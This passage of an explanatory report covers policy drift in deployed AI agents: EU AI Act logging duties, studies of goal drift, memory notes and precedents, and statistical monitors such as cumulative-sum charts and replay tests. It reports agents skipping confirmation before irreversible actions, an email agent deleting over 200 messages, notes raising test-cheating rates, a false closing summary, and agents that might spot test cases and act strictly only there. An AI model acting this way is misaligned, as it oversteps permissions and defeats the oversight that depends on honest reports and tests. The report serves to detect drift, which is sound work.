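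Shared reporting could cause the collusion it is meant to detect. Pricing agents can settle on high prices just by observing one another, and a common log of discounts and stock would give them more to observe. Competition law may also forbid rivals to exchange such information. Sellers could instead send their data to the marketplace operator or an independent monitor, which would return only alarms. But the recipient would then see every seller's business in detail, which is especially worrying if the operator also sells on its own marketplace. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could concentrate power, and they call for further study before anyone adopts them.

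These objections are much weaker against a company's log of its own agents, where the main issue is the privacy of customers and staff. They are strongest against a shared log of full entries. A marketplace could probably get most of what it needs to detect suspicious pricing from the prices and times it already holds.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used to recruit staff or assess creditworthiness. The 45 agents in the hiring example would probably qualify if they operated in the EU, but a desk that gives out $20 credits probably would not.

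Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. It leaves the choice of fields largely open, but logs for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data must identify the people who verified each result. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it as its own) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

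Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system operates, following the provider's instructions. Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on performance after the system goes on sale. Where relevant, that analysis must cover interaction with other AI systems. This requirement comes closest to making providers look for the failures discussed here, but it doesn't give them access to another company's logs.

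The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

Six months is a short time for this kind of monitoring. An agent making 70 decisions a week would leave about 1,800 entries in that time, enough for the test with a known baseline but far too few to compare two periods of 3,000. In the hiring example, a company that kept exactly six months of logs would lose the first half of the year. The company is allowed to keep logs longer, but EU data protection law forbids holding personal data longer than its purpose requires. A company that wants two years of identifiable entries should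 therefore be able to explain which slow changes it is looking for and why shorter records would miss them.

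## How the rule that agents apply changes over time

In an earlier example, the support agent gave a credit for a three-day delay in 2% of cases in January and 30% in April, although the handbook requires five days. In most deployments, the parameters of an agent's language model (the numbers set by training) stay the same until someone replaces the model. So if the agent starts to treat the same kind of parcel differently, either the model or its context has changed. The context is the text the model reads before each decision, which includes the instructions, the conversation so far, the results of earlier actions and any stored notes. Most causes of policy drift change the context.

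### When recent examples outweigh the instruction

A language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, including the agent's own earlier decisions. If an agent was told once to be strict but has since granted fifty generous credits, it will therefore tend to keep granting them.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how well agents keep to an instruction under pressure to pursue a different goal. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio, quarter by quarter, with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies it held. Emails and news articles argued for a competing goal, such as profit, but never ordered the agent to change. The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its budget into shares that suited its goal without pressure and 60% with it, the score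 is 0.2.

The study tested four models with 20 random variations each. When the instruction simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. Telling the agent more forcefully to ignore the other goal reduced drift significantly in every case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the steadiest model overall, but it still scored above 0.9 when simply told to maximise profit.

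In a harder test, the trading agents had a temporary goal of pursuing profit for up to 64 quarters, then had to switch back to cutting emissions. This was like telling the support agent to be generous during a courier strike and then return to the five-day rule. With the forceful instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new investments showed no drift in 240 runs, some longer than 90,000 tokens (fragments of words). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. All the models were worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

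Drift seems to come more from the examples in the context than from its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single repeated token of the same total length, drift was much lower on nearly every measure. When they replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations in this second test were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

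In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models and a forceful instruction. They also had these models take over runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and built a second simulation in which agents set the order of the queue in an emergency room.

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Trading under pressure, 30 quarters | All the newer models held to the goal; GPT-4o mini drifted |
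| Taking over a drifted trading run | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini held consistently; Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash took on the drift |
| Taking over after a 32-quarter temporary goal | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters |
| Taking over a drifted emergency-room run | Most newer models recovered; Qwen3-235B did not |

In the third condition, most of the other models recognised the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but they kept the old shares. The emergency-room task may have been easier because it involved only sorting. Low drift in that task didn't necessarily mean good judgement, since the assigned rule put insured patients first and the pressure was to treat the sickest. Models that were better at putting system instructions above a user's contradictory ones were not reliably better at resisting drift.

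An instruction can also drop out of the context, because software that runs agents for long periods compresses older text to save space. In February 2026, this compression removed an owner's instruction that an email agent confirm before acting, and the agent deleted more than 200 messages it had only been asked to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol cite the incident in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) as a reason to test what agents remember about their permissions.

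It's hard to say how soon the rule an agent applies begins to change. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed long coding sessions and found that some models changed almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. The study measured the models' tone and how they presented themselves, mostly in sessions recorded from other models, so it is only indirect evidence about their decisions.

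### Stored notes and past decisions

A new conversation would remove these examples, but many agents save notes and read them in later sessions. Suppose the manager tells the support agent, during a routine address correction, that it doesn't need to keep asking her to confirm. The agent writes "does not want to be asked for confirmation" and reads this note a month later, before issuing a large refund.

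Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested whether agents' notes from minor tasks lead them to skip checks before serious actions. Agents did 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file, and when they asked for confirmation, the user told them to stop asking. The same models then read their own notes in new sessions that involved serious, irreversible actions. Models that had no notes acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Although the notes came only from coding, they affected everyday tasks such as payments about as much as coding tasks.

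Inaccurate notes were part of the problem. In a sample of 599 notes, 93% stated a broader permission than the user had given. But agents that read the original conversation instead of a note still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes, so accurate notes would not be enough to prevent unsafe actions. The breadth of a note also didn't reliably predict how much harm it would do, so a company can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones.

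Some systems also look up similar past cases before deciding, so one month's lenient approvals could become the next month's precedents and make later decisions more lenient. Precedents can also make a model stricter. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) found that a model approved a case 22 percentage points less often when it saw the facts of similar cases that deserved approval, without their outcomes, than when the search returned nothing. The new case may have looked weaker by comparison. Notes can make agents stricter too. In Liang and colleagues' study, notes left by users who complained about uncritical feedback raised Opus 4.7's rate of finding false flaws in sound arguments from about 1% to 60%. A monitor that checks only for growing leniency would miss such a change.

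### Wording that passes between agents

Agents that read one another's messages could develop a rule that nobody wrote. Suppose the support agent describes a three-day delay as a "goodwill case". The billing agent reads the phrase in a summary, takes it for an official category and starts using it. After a few weeks, both agents grant credits to goodwill cases without checking the delivery date. Repeated rewriting can also exaggerate a statement. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a customer who likes mildly spicy food but is recorded, after several summaries, as someone who "loves very spicy food". Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents could drift until people can no longer follow it. If that happened, a reviewer couldn't recover the rule from the messages.

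Menon and colleagues' takeover runs come closest to measuring this, because one model adopted a course of action it found in another's record. Arike and colleagues tried a similar exchange and found some influence in both directions. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs, while Sonnet's new investments drifted when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. Both experiments involved only one handover, whereas the agents at a service desk would read and answer one another every day.

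### Model and prompt updates

If a supplier replaces the model or a colleague edits the prompt (the agent's written instructions) without announcing it, the payment rate usually jumps suddenly, if it changes at all, but the change can look gradual if the switch is phased in. Suppose the old model grants 2% of three-day claims and the new one grants 30%. If the supplier sends a tenth of the cases to the new model in the first week, half in the fifth and all in the ninth, the overall rate rises from 4.8% to 16% to 30%, although neither model changes its behaviour.

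Small differences in a prompt's wording can affect how well an agent keeps to its goal. Menon and colleagues compared two versions of their prompt, one of which stated explicitly that the budget included shares the agent already held. GPT-5-mini kept to its goal consistently with the explicit version but struggled to do so with the vaguer one, while most other models changed little. Models can also respond very differently to the same kind of history. In one of Liang and colleagues' coding tests, which could be passed only by cheating, notes from earlier, legitimate repairs raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but hardly affected Claude Fable 5's. A company that switched between these models could see a large change in behaviour without changing the notes or the handbook.

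An update can also fail to take effect. Menon and colleagues let agents pursue profit for 15 quarters and then rewrote the prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering. So if the company tightened the handbook in the middle of a long session, an agent might keep applying the old rule, and the log would show the new version number beside decisions based on the old one.

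### Exceptions that reviewers accept

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations get used to breaking their own standards. She studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design didn't allow for. They analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued. Each safe return made that judgement seem sound, and the damage they had already accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, people followed the normal review procedures throughout, so it didn't require anyone to break the rules knowingly.

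The same could happen at the service desk. The manager approves a credit for a parcel that came four days late because it was a wedding present. Nothing bad follows, and the next four-day case seems routine. Then a customer with a three-day delay points out how close that is to four. If the log records the approvals but not the reasons, an agent that reads it will find credits for short delays with no sign that they were exceptions.

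In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent that correctly makes an exception to a rule is then more likely to break that rule. The agent worked through ten requests, and the seventh was one it should not carry out, such as a refund above the approval limit without a manager's approval. In half the runs, the third request was an ordinary one. In the other half, it resembled the seventh, except that someone with authority had lifted the restriction, so the agent was right to carry it out.

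That one legitimate exception made violations more common in all 13 models, although the increase was tiny in some. In Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, the worst affected, violations rose from 84 to 813 in 1,536 runs. In Qwen3.5-9B, they rose from 1 to 45 in 192 runs. One agent claimed in its closing summary that the legal department had released a file that was still on hold. When the researchers edited the record so that an agent appeared to have skipped the exception, it became more likely to skip the forbidden request too. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model they tested.

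These were small models running mostly without step-by-step reasoning, and they had to infer the rule because their instructions didn't state it. The experiment also differs from Vaughan's account, in which engineers knew about the damage and revised their view of how much was safe. Tian and colleagues' agents mostly seem to have mistaken a forbidden item for a permitted one. Three further exceptions added little to the effect of the first, whereas the engineers' standard moved over several years. These experiments didn't test whether a long series of approved exceptions would shift an agent's standard step by step, or whether the manager and her agents would shift together, each taking the other's decisions as normal.

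### Authority that widens in small steps

An agent's permissions can also grow step by step, so *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* recommends reviewing whole sequences of actions. The paper offers no data on how often permissions grow this way.

Cerruti and colleagues measured one version of the process, in which an agent's notes about its permissions become inaccurate. In one of their cases, a buyer may order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000. A manager then restricts the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing record lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The record cannot grant permission, but the model that keeps the notes copies the category into them, and another model then approves $6,000 of reception refreshments.

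The study tested seven models as note-keepers and two others that acted on the notes. When a note-keeper read the whole history at once and filled in a structured record, 0.8% of unauthorised requests led to unauthorised actions. The rate was 27.7% when it updated its previous record after each batch of messages without rereading earlier batches. The models acting on the notes could follow them faithfully and still break the rules. Once the record contained a false permission, they used it in 99% of trials.

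Rebuilding the record from the full history after every three batches cut the rate to 4.3%, but the benefit could disappear quickly. In a smaller test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The researchers wrote these histories to be difficult, so the figures don't measure how often real permissions go wrong.

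### Does drift continue or settle?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift within a conversation settles at a stable level instead of compounding without limit. At each turn, they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the possible next tokens with those GPT-4.1 assigned. Their measure, *D*, is zero when the two sets match and increases as they diverge.

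The tests covered three open models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules while users pressed it to break them. In the other, it played a shop or airline customer. Over eight to ten turns, *D* fluctuated within a band and didn't keep growing. In the customer task, two reminders of the goal lowered the average *D* by 6% to 12%.

This is good evidence against the idea that drift must always accelerate. It also fits Menon and colleagues' finding that most newer models held steady for 30 quarters. But it is weaker evidence that something pulls a drifting model back. To show such a pull, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

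*D*(next) − *D*(now) = *a* + *b* × *D*(now)

If *b* is negative, high values of *D* tend to be followed by a fall. The predicted change is zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*, which the paper treats as the settling level. Its estimates of *b* without reminders lie between −0.96 and −1.43. Random variation around a fixed level, with no pull toward it, would also give a slope of about −1, because an unusually high reading is normally followed by a more ordinary one.

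A slow rise can give almost the same slope. Suppose a desk's approval rate rises by half a percentage point a week, with random variation of about four points either way. The line fitted to many such eight-week records would have a slope of about −0.94, and the "settling level" would be near the middle of the observed values. If the rise continued, the rate would be 26 points higher after a year.

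Two of the fits with reminders are also hard to reconcile with the theory. The estimated level for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. For Llama 3.1 8B, the slope *b* was −2.44, and a slope below −2 describes swings that grow each time.

A researcher can tell settling from continuing drift by checking whether the increases shrink towards zero over a longer record. Another test is to start one agent with a strict history and another with a lenient one, then give them the same cases. If there is a settling level that doesn't depend on history, the two should converge. With ordinary logs, telling a steady rate of 30% from a rise to 31% takes about 26,000 three-day claims from each period, under the same conventions as the earlier calculation for wrongful approvals.

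Even a stable rate may be unacceptable, because a desk that consistently grants 30% of the claims the handbook forbids is still breaking the rule. The rate may also change again when an agent saves a new note or the supplier changes the model. The conversations that Dongre and colleagues studied ended after about ten turns and left no notes for later sessions, so they can't show how one session affects the next.

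There is very little evidence from months of real deployment. None of these experiments followed agents at work in a company. The trading "quarters" passed within a single run, and the longest histories of permissions were written for the test. The deleted emails are a single real case. Rath's proposed measure of drift, the Agent Stability Index (see the next section), also comes from simulation. Mechanisms that researchers have demonstrated over much shorter periods could plausibly produce a gradual rise from 2% to 30% over several months, but nobody has yet shown how common such a rise is.

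A company could gather better evidence by testing two copies of its support agent on the same old cases every month. One copy would keep its accumulated notes and history, and the other would start fresh with the current model and instructions. If only the first copy became more generous, the likely cause would be something it had read or stored. If both did, the company should look for a change to the model or the instructions.

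## Detecting drift in a stream of decisions

Suppose the manager now runs a larger service desk, where twenty agents make 1,400 decisions a week. About 2% of these are exceptions, meaning credits the handbook doesn't allow, so she expects 28 a week. One week there are 34. The agents may be drifting, but even if their behavior hadn't changed, she would see 34 or more exceptions about one week in seven.

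Most methods for detecting drift in agents borrow from the ones factories use to monitor defective parts. The manager chooses something to measure, sets a baseline, adjusts for the mix of cases, adds up the evidence from week to week, and chooses the total that will trigger an alarm.

### Measure, baseline and case mix

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a complicated workflow can often be reduced to a single number per period, to which standard statistical methods can be applied. But the choice of number determines which changes can be detected. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons. Its approval rate would not show this change. The paper suggests also tracking the agent's written reasoning, but acknowledges that this reasoning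 may not match how the agent decides.

The exception rate is a better measure of policy drift than the approval rate because it directly compares what agents do with the written rule. However, measuring it means judging 1,400 decisions, which takes 117 hours and would now have to be repeated every week.

The baseline should come from a period when someone has checked that the agents were applying the rule properly. The manager also needs a separate baseline rate for each kind of case, so she can work out how many exceptions to expect from a given week's cases. If late parcels normally produce exceptions in 1% of cases and damaged goods in 3%, a week with 700 of each should produce 7 + 21 = 28 exceptions.

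She then converts each week's count into a standard score:

*z*ₜ = (*x*ₜ − *e*ₜ) / *s*ₜ

*t* is the week number, *x*ₜ is the number of exceptions found that week, *e*ₜ is the number expected from that week's cases, and *s*ₜ is the standard deviation of the count at an unchanged desk. With 28 expected exceptions in 1,400 decisions, the standard deviation is about 5.2, so a week with 34 exceptions has a score of 6/5.2, or about 1.1.

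### Adding up the evidence

The simplest rule is to raise an alarm when a single week's score exceeds 3. This catches large jumps quickly, but it ignores the previous weeks, so it is slow to notice a small rise that persists. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

*S*ₜ is the total after week *t*, starting at zero. Each week the manager subtracts an allowance, *k*, so the total tends to fall while the desk is behaving normally. The "max" keeps the total from going below zero. Otherwise, a good spring could push it so low that a bad summer wouldn't raise an alarm. The chart raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit, *h*.

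*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, gives the best value of *k* as half the shift one wants to detect. The common choice of *k* = 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation, which is about five extra exceptions a week at this desk. The manager uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

Now suppose the exception rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, or from an average of 28 exceptions a week to 35. The next seven weeks might look like this.

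| Week | Exceptions | *z* | *S* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 33 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 38 | 1.91 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.19 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 36 | 1.53 | 2.58 |
| 5 | 39 | 2.10 | 4.18 |
| 6 | 32 | 0.76 | 4.45 |
| 7 | 37 | 1.72 | 5.66 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 7. The single-week rule never does, because it requires at least 44 exceptions in one week and every week here is well below that.

The average time to an alarm is also about seven weeks. The rise of 7 exceptions is 1.34 standard deviations, so the total grows by about 0.84 a week after the allowance. With that growth, an approximation that Bourazas gives puts the average at 6.7 weeks. Under the single-week rule, each week at the higher rate has a 7.7% chance of reaching 44, so the average wait is 1/0.077, or about 13 weeks. About one wait in eight would be longer than six months.

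If the weekly counts follow a bell curve, the chart would average 938 weeks between false alarms, by the same approximation, and the single-week rule would average 741. But counts of rare events include slightly more very high weeks than a bell curve predicts, so both rules raise false alarms more often than these figures suggest.

| | Cumulative-sum chart | Single-week rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average wait for an alarm after a rise to 2.5% | 7 weeks | 13 weeks |
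| Average time between false alarms, assuming a bell curve | 938 weeks | 741 weeks |
| Average time between false alarms, allowing for lopsided counts | about 700 weeks | 354 weeks |

The chart detects this rise in about half the time and gives about half as many false alarms. The single-week rule is faster for shifts larger than about 2.5 standard deviations, according to JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length)*, a guide from a maker of statistical software. It is easy to run the chart and the rule together.

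The manager can move the alarm line depending on how serious each kind of mistake is. Lowering *h* to 4 would cut the average wait to about five and a half weeks, but false alarms would come about every 5 years instead of every 13. She could also save money by investigating only a random quarter of the decisions. That would take 29 hours a week, but with the same *k* and *h*, the average wait would rise to about 20 weeks.

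Even a small error in the baseline matters, because the chart adds it again every week. If the true rate was 2.1% all along and she recorded it as 2.0%, false alarms would come about every two years.

### A baseline that follows the drift

The chart can miss slow drift if the baseline is a moving average, such as the average of the previous twelve weeks. Suppose the exception rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a week, from 2% to about 3% over two years. The moving average rises with it, so a typical week has only 0.9 more exceptions than the baseline rate would give. The chart's allowance is 2.6 exceptions a week, so the total keeps falling back toward zero, and any alarm would be mostly due to chance. With the baseline fixed at 2%, the chart would normally raise an alarm within the first year.

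*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) observes that drift detectors in machine learning commonly include each new observation in the average they compare it with. In hospital monitoring, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) warned in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* that this kind of continual updating can hide small, gradual changes.

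A fixed baseline can cause false alarms if the agents are supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that asked one another questions and stored the answers. The answers to ten of the fifty questions changed over time, so even a healthy system had to keep changing. A chart with a fixed baseline raised repeated alarms although the agents were only updating their answers as the facts changed. A chart that compared each step with the previous 200 stayed mostly within its limits. But a rolling baseline also adjusts to harmful changes if they are slow enough, and Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow harmful change.

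Such a chart can detect even a sudden, permanent change only for a while. Once every observation in the window comes from after the change, the chart is no more likely to raise an alarm than it was before the change. Helm and colleagues prove this for independent observations. They say the observations in their own simulation weren't independent, but the basic point doesn't seem to depend on that assumption.

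The conflict is milder at the service desk because the rules are written in a handbook. Delivery times may change every day, but the definition of an exception changes only when someone rewrites the rule. The manager can keep a fixed baseline for the exception rate and start a new one when the company changes the handbook. She shouldn't start a new one just because the supplier has released a new model, since its effect is one of the things she wants to detect.

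### Cases that imitate drift

A bad batch of packaging could distort the chart, just as the courier strike distorted the approval rate earlier. If the mix changes from 700 late parcels and 700 damaged items to 350 and 1,050, the desk should expect 3.5 + 31.5 = 35 exceptions, the same number as in the example where the rate rises to 2.5%. A chart still set to 28 would raise a false alarm after about seven weeks.

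A change in mix can also hide drift. With 1,050 late parcels and 350 damaged items, the expected number of exceptions is 21. If the agents still make 28, the overall rate hasn't changed, but they are making a third more than they should.

Steiner and colleagues show how a chart can mislead without the adjustment. They studied 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998, using the first two years to estimate how each patient's condition affected the risk of death within 30 days. The estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%. On an unadjusted chart, the trainee surgeons seemed unusually good, while one experienced surgeon seemed to be losing too many patients. The trainees had been given easier cases and the experienced surgeon harder ones. After the adjustment, neither result was unusual.

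Their chart updates after every patient by an amount that depends on the patient's predicted risk of death. For a patient with a 2.5% risk, the total rises by 0.67 after a death and falls by 0.02 after survival. For a patient whose risk is a little over 50%, it rises by about 0.26 or falls by about 0.43. These step sizes come from comparing the hypothesis that the odds of death are as predicted with the hypothesis that they have doubled. The researchers set their limit to give a false alarm about every 9,600 patients. When the odds did double, the chart needed 215 patients on average to detect it, while a simpler chart that added up actual minus predicted deaths needed 485.

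The adjustment depends on each case being described accurately. Steiner and colleagues note that some risk factors depend on the surgeon's own judgement, so a surgeon could exaggerate them, knowingly or not, and always seem to do better than predicted. An agent that labels its own cases creates the same problem. If it starts filing doubtful late-parcel claims under "damaged goods", the expected number of exceptions rises and some of the drift disappears from the chart. The labels should come from information the agent can't influence, such as the courier's delivery record.

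### Replaying old cases

Another way to deal with case mix is to replay the same old cases every month, as in the test suggested earlier with two copies of the support agent. The manager could use 500 closed cases with known right answers. Each copy should have its agent's current notes and instructions but be unable to make real payments or save new notes. Because the cases stay the same, they can't be the cause of any change in the answers.

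*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends a test of this kind after every update, along with a second set of fresh cases. Its measure of drift is the probability that two successive versions of the system choose different outcomes for the same request:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

In this formula, *x* is a request, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome that version *t* chooses for it, such as answering, refusing or passing it to a person. A value above zero shows which requests someone should look at, but it doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong, because an update may correct earlier mistakes. The measure would miss a change from a $10 credit to a $20 credit, since both are credits, so the manager would need to compare the amounts too.

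Language models can also give different answers to the same question without having changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. The manager should run the 500 cases twice on the same day to measure normal disagreement. If 5% of the answers differ, about 25 cases will change between months even without drift.

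The direction of the changes is more informative, because random changes should go both ways about equally often. If 20 of the 25 cases change from a refusal to a credit and 5 change the other way, the agents have probably become more generous. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 250.

Replayed cases are less reliable if the agents can recognise them as tests. An old case may contain last year's dates or a familiar customer name, and the payment software may respond differently in a test. An agent that notices these differences could apply the handbook strictly to the old cases and keep granting exceptions to real customers. The exception rate in the replayed cases would then stay flat while the live rate rose.

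The manager can make replayed cases harder to recognise by changing names and dates while keeping the important facts, and by preventing the agents from remembering earlier replays. She can also compare the replayed results with live cases that have similar facts. If the live rate rises and the replayed rate doesn't, the agents may be recognising the tests, or the live cases may have changed in a way she hasn't adjusted for. A steady rate on replayed cases is therefore some evidence against drift, but doesn't rule it out.

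### Why looking every week needs a different test

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate is designed to be used once. If the manager applies it separately to each week's decisions, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year at an unchanged desk is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If she instead tests all the decisions so far each week, the chance is lower because successive tests share most of their data, but it is still about one in three after fifty weeks.

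*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) found the same problem in repeated tests of prediction models whose accuracy wasn't changing. Uncorrected testing gave many false alarms, while methods based on cumulative sums kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

A sequential test controls the chance of a false alarm over the whole time someone is watching. To test whether the exception rate has risen from 2% to 2.5%, the manager starts with 1. Each time she finds an exception, she multiplies by 1.25, because an exception is 1.25 times as likely at the higher rate. For each decision that isn't an exception, she multiplies by 0.975/0.98, or about 0.995. The result is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the higher rate explains the record than the lower one.

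If the desk hasn't changed, a new decision leaves the likelihood ratio the same on average, because 0.02 × 1.25 + 0.98 × (0.975/0.98) = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and stays the same on average at each step has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. So the manager can check the ratio after every decision and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the rate is 2.5% from the start, she will need about 5,200 decisions on average, or just under four weeks, to raise the alarm.

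This test is slow to detect drift in a desk that has behaved properly for a long time. The ratio shrinks while the rate stays at 2%, and after a year it would be so close to zero that a rise to 2.5% would take about another year to bring it up to 20.

The cumulative-sum chart solves this problem. Bourazas shows that it is essentially the same test, using the logarithm of the ratio, but with the total reset to zero whenever it becomes negative. The reset lets the chart respond quickly to a change that begins after years of good behaviour. However, the chart will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so analysts describe its false alarms by the average time between them.

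These calculations assume that one week's result doesn't affect the next. That may be wrong for agents that read their own past decisions, since one bad week could make another more likely. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between successive values reduces the average time between false alarms from 200 periods to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each value from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors. This needs care at the service desk, because if last week's exceptions lead to more exceptions this week, that influence may be part of the drift the manager is looking for.

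### Comparing what agents say over time

Counting exceptions requires a rule that defines an exception. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025; ICML 2026) proposes a more general method, the Temporal Data Kernel Perspective Space, which looks for any change in how agents answer a fixed set of questions. It uses only the agents' answers, so it works even when nobody can inspect the model or its notes.

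The method asks every agent the same questions on several dates, repeating each question on each date because the answers vary. A separate program, called an embedding model, converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then averages the lists for each agent's repeated answers to the same question on the same date. This produces a table for each agent on each date, with one row per question.

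The next step is to measure the distance between every pair of tables, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. These pairs include different agents on the same date and the same agent on different dates. Finally, the method draws a kind of map with one point for each agent on each date, placing the points so that the distances between them match the distances between the tables as closely as possible. In symbols, it chooses positions *z* that minimise

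Σ (‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ − *D*ᵢⱼ)²

where *i* and *j* are any two points, ‖*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ‖ is the distance between them on the map, and *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between their tables. (These positions have nothing to do with the *z* scores of the cumulative-sum chart.) If an agent's answers change from March to September, its point moves.

An agent's point will move a little even if the agent hasn't changed, because its answers vary. To test whether it has moved more than that, Bridgeford and Helm pool the agent's answers from both dates, split them at random into two new groups, and measure the distance again. They repeat this many times, and conclude that the agent has changed if the real distance is larger than 95% of the random ones.

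A second test checks whether a whole group of agents has changed. It compares the group's points on the two dates, then randomly swaps the dates for some agents and repeats the comparison. This is much faster because it doesn't redraw the map each time. In simulations, the group test had a false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%, while the rate for the individual test was between 5% and 10%. Using separate answers to draw the map and to measure the movement lowered the individual test's rate to about 5%, but made the test somewhat less sensitive.

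To test the method on a real change, Bridgeford and Helm built 99 agents that imitated members of the US Congress. All the agents used the same language model, which stayed the same throughout, but each could search a different member's Twitter posts. For each of 14 dates from 2018 to 2024, they asked every agent 100 questions about public health, 100 about general politics, and 100 about sweets and chocolate, giving it access only to posts written by that date. The COVID-19 pandemic should have changed what members wrote about health but not their views on chocolate.

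For the health questions, the largest shifts came around the first two years of the pandemic. The correlation between the size of a shift and its closeness to that period was 0.51 for health (*p* = 0.014), 0.34 for politics, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.01 for sweets. With only 13 intervals between dates, the difference between health and politics could easily be chance. But the result for sweets makes it less likely that the health result came from a general change in how members wrote.

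The experiment shows the method can detect a change in what an agent reads, one of the main causes of drift. But it involved a single large event, and the agents didn't work together or make decisions. The choice of questions matters a great deal, and Bridgeford and Helm say there is no good guidance on how many or what kinds of questions are enough. The tests don't show what caused a change or whether it was harmful. If the support agent became more polite, its point could move even though it granted the same credits.

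The charts that Helm and colleagues tested on their five simulated agents reduce the same kind of map to one number per date for the whole system, so an alarm doesn't show which agent has changed. The method therefore seems most useful as a supplement to the exception rate, since it might detect a change that nobody thought to count.

### The Agent Stability Index

Rath's Agent Stability Index, published in January 2026, combines twelve measures of an agent system into one score. The measures fall into four groups, and each runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

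| Group | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---:|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent requests; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Which tools agents use, in what order, and with what settings |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement; messages needed to hand over a task; whether agents keep to their roles |
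| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers; new kinds of error; how often people have to intervene |

The index is a weighted sum of the four group averages. It uses the latest 50 interactions and signals drift when the score is below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

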